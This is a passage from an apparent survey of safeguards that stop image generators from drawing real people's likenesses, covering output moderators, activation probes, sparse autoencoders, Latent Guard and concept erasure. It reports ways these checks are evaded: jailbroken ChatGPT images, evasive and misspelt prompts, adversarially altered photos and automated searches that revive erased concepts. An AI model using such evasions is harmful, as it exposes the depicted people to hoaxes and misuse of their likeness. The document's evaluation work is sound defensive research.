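Choi and colleagues came closer to testing recognition. They ran four open filters on 207 political pictures they had obtained by getting past ChatGPT's safeguards and on 207 harmless pictures of political figures.

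Three of the filters are classifiers for sexual and similar content. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless pictures, the best caught 15.5% of the political ones and the worst caught none. These low rates are unsurprising because the classifiers weren't trained to detect political pictures.

The fourth filter was LlavaGuard, a multimodal moderator that accepts a written policy. Under its standard policy, it caught 33 of the 207 pictures (15.9%) and flagged none of the harmless ones. It mostly reacted to visible symbols, such as a Nazi flag. Choi and colleagues then gave it a policy that described fabricated political scenes, without retraining it, and it caught 99 pictures (47.8%) and wrongly flagged one harmless picture. Many of the earlier misses therefore came from a policy that didn't cover the problem, which is easy to fix.

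The filter still missed 108 pictures. It often failed to recognise the person and described heads of state as "a man in a suit". It also tended to treat writing in languages other than English as safe. When a picture showed a leader with a slogan on a sign, the filter couldn't determine whether the leader actually held that view.

Choi and colleagues then added a text-side defence, in which a language model restates an evasive request so that the prompt filter can assess it more easily. Without new defences, 86% of the 240 evasive requests succeeded. The text-side defence alone reduced that to 18%, or 44 requests. The image filter stopped 16 of the 44 resulting pictures, leaving 28, or 11.7% of the 240 requests, which Choi and colleagues report as 11%.

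Most of the improvement therefore came from checking the text. The image filter alone would have let through 108 of the 240 requests (45%). An output check is not necessarily better than a prompt check, even though it examines the picture people object to, because it has to recognise the person from the face, while a prompt often contains strong clues about who is meant. However, LlavaGuard is an open research model, and a commercial monitor may recognise many more people.

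Multimodal models vary widely in this respect. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested whether InternVL3.5-14B, another open model, could name celebrities from photographs. The model recognised Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time, but recognised Cristiano Ronaldo in only one of four photographs and Lionel Messi in none, twice mistaking him for Ronaldo. As a moderator, it might reliably protect the two presidents but fail to protect Messi, one of the world's most famous athletes.

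GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse to identify people in pictures, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). This protects strangers' privacy, but a company that used a similar model as a moderator would have to let it recognise people internally. OpenAI has not published which people its monitor can recognise.

A company could also tell the moderator whom to look for. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026) compared how well a face matcher and GPT-4o found leading candidates in Instagram pictures. The face matcher needed reference photographs, and the prompt to GPT-4o asked about a particular candidate. Both methods therefore started from a list of people.

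Recognition can also fail when someone deliberately manipulates an image. Zhang and colleagues subtly altered photographs of public figures and found that they passed one system's upload check 86% of the time.

### Facts outside the picture

Even an output check that recognised everyone perfectly would make mistakes whenever the same picture is permitted in one case and forbidden in another. Imagine 100 requests that all produce much the same realistic picture of Merrow advertising a brand of tea. She has agreed to the advertisement in only 30 of them. A check that examines only the picture has to treat all 100 alike. If it blocks them, it over-blocks 30, and if it allows them, 70 leak.

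In general, if a share q of the requests for one picture is forbidden, no check based on the picture alone can have an error rate below

min(q, 1 − q).

Better face recognition cannot reduce this figure, because the picture doesn't contain the missing fact. The picture also doesn't show a person's legal age or whether they are still alive.

Once the check has recognised Merrow, the company can look up these facts in its register, if the register is current and includes her.

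No register can supply the context in which people will see the picture. A realistic image of Merrow in a hospital bed could be a still from a film she agreed to appear in. It becomes a hoax when someone posts it with a false caption, after the generator's check. A platform that checks uploads, as YouTube does, can consider the caption and the account, but by then the picture exists and its maker can post it elsewhere.

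## Detectors that read the model's internal representation of a person

If a generator draws the face of Dana Merrow, the invented singer, from several different wordings, its *activations* for these requests must become similar at some point. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next. An *internal concept detector* reads them to tell whom the model is representing. A company that uses one doesn't have to foresee every wording that leads to Merrow's face, and it can stop a request before the picture is finished if the detector identifies her early.

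However, the states may not become alike until the last steps, when the generator determines the details of the face. In that case, such a detector has little advantage over an output check.

### Neurons that respond to one person

CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, provides the best-known evidence that a model can represent a person independently of whether they appear in a photograph, a drawing or writing. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined CLIP's *neurons*, single units that each produce one number for a given input. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". Others responded to real people, including Lady Gaga and Donald Trump. In 2005 neuroscientists had described similar cells in the human brain, one of which responded to photographs and drawings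 of Halle Berry and to her written name.

The researchers in the CLIP study examined the half of CLIP that processes images, so the written names were pictures of text. The finding doesn't show that a typed prompt activates the same neurons. Some connection is likely, since CLIP's training pushes a picture and its caption towards similar embeddings.

To see how selective the Trump neuron was, the researchers labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Of the images that raised it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. At lower levels it also responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, whom a detector could exclude with a high threshold. But an image related to Trump is not always a likeness of him. The neuron also responded to his slogans and campaign hats, so a detector could flag an image of a stranger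 wearing one of those hats.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons, not one neuron each. The Trump neuron, for example, helps represent Pence. Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They think training data from 2016 instead of 2019 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well. A company therefore can't expect to find one neuron for each protected person, and would have to search again whenever it changed models.

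A model may store information even if no single neuron represents it. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, notes that CLIP can often identify San Francisco as the location of a photograph, although the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the model stores this information as a *direction*, a weighted combination of many neurons, or as some more complex pattern. Most later detectors look for directions.

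### Features for known and unknown names

Language models also have directions that respond to names, but some show only whether the model recognises the name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) found such directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits a model's activations into many *features*, few of which are active at once. People can often interpret these features individually.

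The researchers asked two versions of the language model Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature they then calculated

s = (share of known items that activate it) − (share of unknown items that activate it).

A feature with s near 1 responds almost only to items the model has information about, and one with s near −1 almost only to items it doesn't. The best features worked for all four types of item. "Michael Jordan" activated the feature for known items, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the one for unknown items.

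These features also affect what the model does. When the researchers artificially raised the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player.

The "known" feature responds to both Michael Jordan and San Francisco, so a safeguard can't use it to identify who will appear in a picture. It could still reduce over-blocking. If the model doesn't recognise a name, the name alone is unlikely to produce a likeness, as *NAMESAKES* found for obscure people, so a company could skip stricter checks. This would require an image generator's text encoder to have similar features, which the study didn't test. "Michael Joordan" is also only one example, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for misspellings in general.

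### Building a detector for one person

A *linear probe* is the simplest detector that looks for a particular person. Write h for the list of activations at one layer while the model handles a request. A company could build a probe for Merrow in four steps:

1. Run many requests through the generator, some of which produce Merrow's face and some of which don't.
2. Record h for each request, and label it by whether the finished picture shows her.
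3. Find the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups, usually by logistic regression.
4. For each new request, compute p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) and block the request if p reaches a threshold τ.

The labels matter most. If the company labels requests by whether they contain her name, the probe may learn only to detect the name, and it would miss the same descriptions that a name list misses. The examples without her face should include requests about Dana Merrow the dentist.

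A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. For each feature j, it computes a weighted sum of the activations, uⱼ = wⱼ·h + bⱼ. In the kind Ferrando and colleagues used, the feature's value is

zⱼ = uⱼ if uⱼ > θⱼ, and zⱼ = 0 otherwise,

where θⱼ is a threshold learned in training. A second step tries to rebuild the original activations from the features. If ĥ is the rebuilt version, training minimises

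‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features),

so that the features preserve as much information as possible while few are active. Someone then has to find the feature that responds to Merrow. The detector blocks a request if that feature's value exceeds a chosen cut-off κ.

Both detectors compare a weighted sum of activations with a fixed number. The probe fires when w·h + b reaches ln(τ / (1 − τ)), and the autoencoder feature fires when wⱼ·h + bⱼ exceeds the larger of θⱼ and κ. Logistic regression fits the probe's weights to separate Merrow from everyone else, while autoencoder training fits weights to represent all the model's activations using only a few features at a time. The probe should therefore do better when there are plenty of labelled examples. But if the autoencoder feature really stands for Merrow, it might need fewer examples and work better on unfamiliar wordings.

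### Do sparse autoencoders beat simple probes?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested that possible advantage on the activations of language models. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they picked the method that did best on a validation set and measured it on new examples. When they added probes built on autoencoder features to the ordinary methods, they picked one of the new probes for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The autoencoder probes also brought no average improvement when examples were scarce or one answer was rare, and they did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

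Unfamiliar wording is the more important test for a safeguard. In eight tasks, the researchers changed the inputs after training, and in the three about historical figures, the changes included altering their names. Logistic regression often performed better than the autoencoder probes. One feature identified sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The feature responded to the English phrase more than to its meaning. A feature that similarly responded to one spelling of Merrow's name would have the weakness that an internal detector is supposed to remove.

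A physics model gave a similar result. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted one kind of measurement error with an AUC of 0.925, but no single autoencoder feature passed the tests for that task. The model contained the information, but the autoencoder hadn't isolated it in one feature.

A feature's label can also mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These did almost as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on a test of how interpretable the features were and 0.69 against 0.72 on a probing test. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

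Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examined features differently, by calculating which words each one makes the model more likely to produce. Under their thresholds, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of words. But in 88% to 100% of the pairs they tested in a Gemma and a Llama model, switching off such a feature affected its top word more than switching off a comparable feature did. So some features have a clear effect, and a company would have to verify this for each one it relied on. A feature that represents a person could fail this test and still be useful, because it might respond to many descriptions of her without promoting any particular word.

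Another complaint is that two autoencoders trained on the same model can find different features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents a related method whose features vary less between training runs and whose probing scores are close to those of the best autoencoders. That would make a detector easier to reproduce after retraining, though not more accurate. These results don't count against reading activations in general, since the simple probes that did well also read them.

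### Latent Guard and its list of concepts

Training a separate probe for each protected person means collecting new examples whenever someone is added. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that accepts new entries without retraining. One of its examples is the name of a new US president after an election.

The check has a list of concepts, such as "murder". CLIP's text encoder converts both the prompt and each listed concept into numbers. A small trained layer then picks out the parts of the prompt most relevant to the concept and produces two embeddings, g_c for the concept and g_p,c for the prompt as seen in relation to it. The check blocks the prompt if, for any concept c on the list,

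1 − cos(g_c, g_p,c) < γ,

where γ is a threshold. For training, a language model wrote prompts around 578 harmful concepts and a harmless twin of each prompt. "A man gets murdered", for instance, became "a man gets kissed". Training moved each concept closer to the harmful prompts about it and away from the harmless ones.

The researchers then tested 145 concepts that had not appeared in training. The harmful prompts used the listed word, a synonym, or a string generated by an automated attack to have the same effect on the text encoder. The table gives the share of prompts each method classified correctly. Half the prompts were harmless, so guessing would score 50%.

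| Method | Listed word | Synonym | Attack string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text blocklist | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Language model with 7 billion parameters | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

These figures also show how much recall each method lost. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts,

accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2.

Every column used the same harmless prompts, so each method's false-positive rate stayed constant and its recall changed by twice as much as its accuracy. With synonyms, the blocklist lost about 83 percentage points of recall and Latent Guard lost about 9. This is the clearest evidence that a check on internal representations can depend much less on wording than a check on the words themselves.

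The attack strings may have been a fairly easy test for Latent Guard. They had nearly the same effect on the text encoder as the original word, and Latent Guard reads the encoder's output. An attack aimed at Latent Guard itself could succeed more often. The language model was also small, and current ones would probably score higher.

Latent Guard still depends on a list, but of concepts instead of strings. Its accuracy on another collection of prompts fell from 79.4% with the full list to 60.0% with half of it and 54.8% with a tenth. The tests covered harmful concepts rather than people, so they don't show whether an entry for Merrow would catch descriptions of her. Even if it did, it might also block a request for an image of a man reading her biography, because that prompt is partly about her.

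Some internal detectors need no list. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used a small network to classify prompts as safe or unsafe from the numbers that a text encoder computes for the end-of-prompt marker, which combine information from the whole prompt. Attacks that replaced explicit words succeeded in 1.3% to 5.5% of cases, and attacks that inserted odd symbols succeeded in at most 1.1%. But the detector covered general harmful categories, such as pornography and violence. A detector needs examples or an entry specific to Merrow to recognise her.

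### Erasing five people from video generators

*Concept erasure* instead changes the generator so that it no longer draws the person. *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Queen Elizabeth and Taylor Swift in the video generators CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo.

The method first trains a sparse autoencoder on each generator's activations and reserves a group of features for each of five people. The generator's own attention maps serve as labels by marking where each person appears, and the training penalises features that respond elsewhere or to someone else. The method then keeps the features that respond more strongly to the target than to the background or any of the other four people. While the generator makes a video, these features mark the part of each frame where the target is emerging, and the method steers only that part towards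 a harmless alternative.

There were 400 prompts for each person, half for training and half for testing. Software that recognises celebrities then examined the test videos.

| Average share of videos in which the software found the person | CogVideoX | HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|
| The target, before erasure | 63.4% | 67.1% |
| The target, after erasure | 8.0% | 19.2% |
| The other four people, after erasure | 58.6% | 61.5% |

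Erasure removed 87% of the target's detections in CogVideoX and 71% in HunyuanVideo. Detections of the others fell by about 8%, also relative to their rates before erasure. That loss is modest for five very famous faces, but it would matter if a company erased hundreds of people and the losses added up.

The 8.0% is not a leak rate, because the software found the target in only about two-thirds of the unedited videos. Either the generators often produced a poor likeness or the software missed good ones. If it missed good ones, it would also miss some of the likenesses that remained after erasure.

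Wang and colleagues also measured how specific the features were. On average, 76% of the activation of a person's features came from videos of that person, compared with 37% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. A feature that responded equally to all five people in the test would score 20%. The share would probably fall with thousands of people, including lookalikes, because the test had only five people who don't look much alike.

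Success at detecting a person doesn't guarantee success at erasing them, or the reverse. In tests on nudity in HunyuanVideo, subtracting the relevant features from the activations lowered the nudity rate only from 68.1% to 51.3%, while using the same features to mark where to steer the generator lowered it to 7.1%. The features were much more useful for locating the content than for removing it directly. That is encouraging for detection, but Wang and colleagues didn't report how often the features for a person were active when the person was absent, or inactive when the person was visible. Both rates are needed to compare the features with an output check.

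Detection also leaves the company more choice. If Merrow agrees to one advertisement, a company with a detector can allow that picture and block the rest, whereas a generator that can no longer draw her couldn't produce even the permitted advertisement.

The tests with prompts designed to defeat the safeguard covered only nudity. With the method, nudity appeared in 2.6% to 6.8% of cases, compared with 14.5% to 30.5% in the unedited generators. No equivalent test covered the five people, and a misspelt name or an indirect description could give a different result.

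### When an erased concept returns

Erasing a concept often stops a generator from drawing it on request but leaves the generator able to draw it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven erasure methods on an early version of Stable Diffusion, using ten kinds of object and three art styles. When they requested an erased concept by name, it appeared in at most 4.4% of the pictures. They then used an automated search to find inputs that would make the model draw it again.

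| Erasure method | Erased concept found, ordinary prompt | Erased concept found, after search | Unrelated concepts still drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-X | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-U | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

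All seven methods looked successful on ordinary prompts. After the search, the concept returned in most pictures for three of them. The methods that resisted the search did more damage to the generator's ability to draw other things. Resistance to one test also didn't guarantee resistance to another. When a model edited with STEREO finished pictures that the original model had begun, the erased concept appeared in up to 21.2% of cases.

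Faces might behave differently from objects, but the result suggests that requests using a person's name are not a reliable test of whether a model has erased that person. A concept that persists after erasure may even help a detector. If the generator can still form Merrow's face, its activations may still contain a signal that a probe can find when an unusual prompt produces the face.

Moving a method to a newer generator can also weaken it. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted an earlier autoencoder method to the image generator FLUX.1 Dev and drew ten pictures for each harmful prompt. The share of prompts with at least one unsafe picture rose from 54.0% to 57.3%. A new method, which chooses where in the network to intervene, did better, but 38.0% of prompts still produced at least one unsafe picture.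 These tests concerned harmful content in general. Xue, Wang and colleagues argue that a harmful idea may be faint in the text representation and become clear only once the model connects it with the emerging picture. If the same holds for people, a detector that examines only the text encoder could miss someone who would be detectable at that later stage.

### Attacks and little-known people

A detector can respond to the wrong evidence. OpenAI found that text in an image could control CLIP's neurons, and that dollar signs in a picture of a dog made the model classify the dog as a piggy bank. A detector built on such neurons might flag an image of a crowd holding signs with a politician's name, even if the politician is absent. Text might also make the detector miss a face that is present. An attacker who can measure the detector's score can search for inputs that lower it without changing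 the face. Companies can make this harder by keeping the detector secret and limiting repeated attempts, but users still learn something from each refusal.

The model may also have no stable feature for a little-known person. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. If people's faces follow the same pattern, an autoencoder will find features for presidents and pop stars but miss those for most local officials.

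The lack of a separate autoencoder feature for a person often does no harm, because the generator can't draw many of these people from their names either. But it may have learned some of them just well enough to draw them. A labelled probe might detect them if the company can collect enough examples. For uploaded photographs of people the model never learned, a face matcher is better, because one reference photograph can be enough.

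### Comparing the checks on the same people

None of these studies compares a name filter, an output check and an internal detector on misspelled and paraphrased prompts about the same people. Liu and colleagues came closest. They tested a blocklist and an internal detector on the same reworded prompts, but the prompts were about harmful concepts instead of people, and they did not compare either method with an output check.

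A direct comparison could start with 300 people at different levels of fame. Each would have an entry in the name filter, reference photographs for the output check, and a probe or feature for the internal detector. Testers would then write several kinds of request about each person:

| Request | Main question |
|---|---|
| Correct name | How well does each check work in the easiest case? |
| Small misspelling or alias | Does the name filter miss likenesses that the others catch? |
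| Description without a name | Does the internal detector respond to the person or to the name? |
| Namesake or lookalike | Which checks block the wrong person? |
| The person mentioned but not shown | Do checks on text and activations block harmless pictures? |

With all safeguards switched off, the generator would draw a picture for every request. Viewers who know the person's face but haven't seen the request would decide whether the picture is a recognisable likeness. Testers would treat every likeness as forbidden and then run all three checks on the same material.

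Testers should compare the checks at the same false-positive rate, or a stricter check will look better because it blocks more. A name filter may have only a few settings, so testers could measure its false-positive rate first and adjust the other two checks to match. The probe's training examples should leave out some kinds of wording entirely. Otherwise, a good result on descriptions might only show that the probe was trained on similar ones.

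The main result would be each check's recall for each kind of request and level of fame. If only the internal detector catches b of the n likenesses and only the output check catches c, the difference in recall is (b − c) / n. Reporting b and c separately would also show how many more likenesses a company would catch by using both checks.

Testers need about 140 independent likenesses in each group to estimate a recall near 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. If only one misspelling in ten still produces the right face, they will need about 1,400 misspelt requests for each level of fame. A detector tends to catch or miss pictures of the same person together, so adding people would improve the estimate more than adding pictures of the same few. Testers should repeat the comparison whenever the generator changes, because the probes and features are specific to one model.

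### Why activations don't contain current consent

Even a detector that performed best in this comparison would establish only who is in the picture. Suppose Merrow allows a company to use her likeness, then withdraws her consent on a Tuesday. A user makes the same request on Monday and on Wednesday, with the same model and the same random starting point. The activations are identical on both days, so any detector that depends only on them returns the same result. But the correct result changed when Merrow withdrew her consent, so the detector must be wrong on one of the two days.

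A model may have learned legal facts that were public before it was trained, but those facts can go out of date. One task in Kantamneni and colleagues' collection is to tell from a language model's activations whether a person is alive. A probe could do well on people who died long ago and still classify someone who died last week as alive. Ferrando and colleagues found that songs released after their models' training data ended activated the "unknown" feature more often. Retraining would bring a model up to date for a while, but a private contract between Merrow and an advertiser would probably never appear in the training data.

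A company could add the missing fact to the prompt, for example with a note that Merrow has withdrawn her consent. The activations would then reflect the note, and a probe might detect it correctly. But to write the note, the company would have to look up her consent in its register, so it would no longer need a probe to find out whether she consents.
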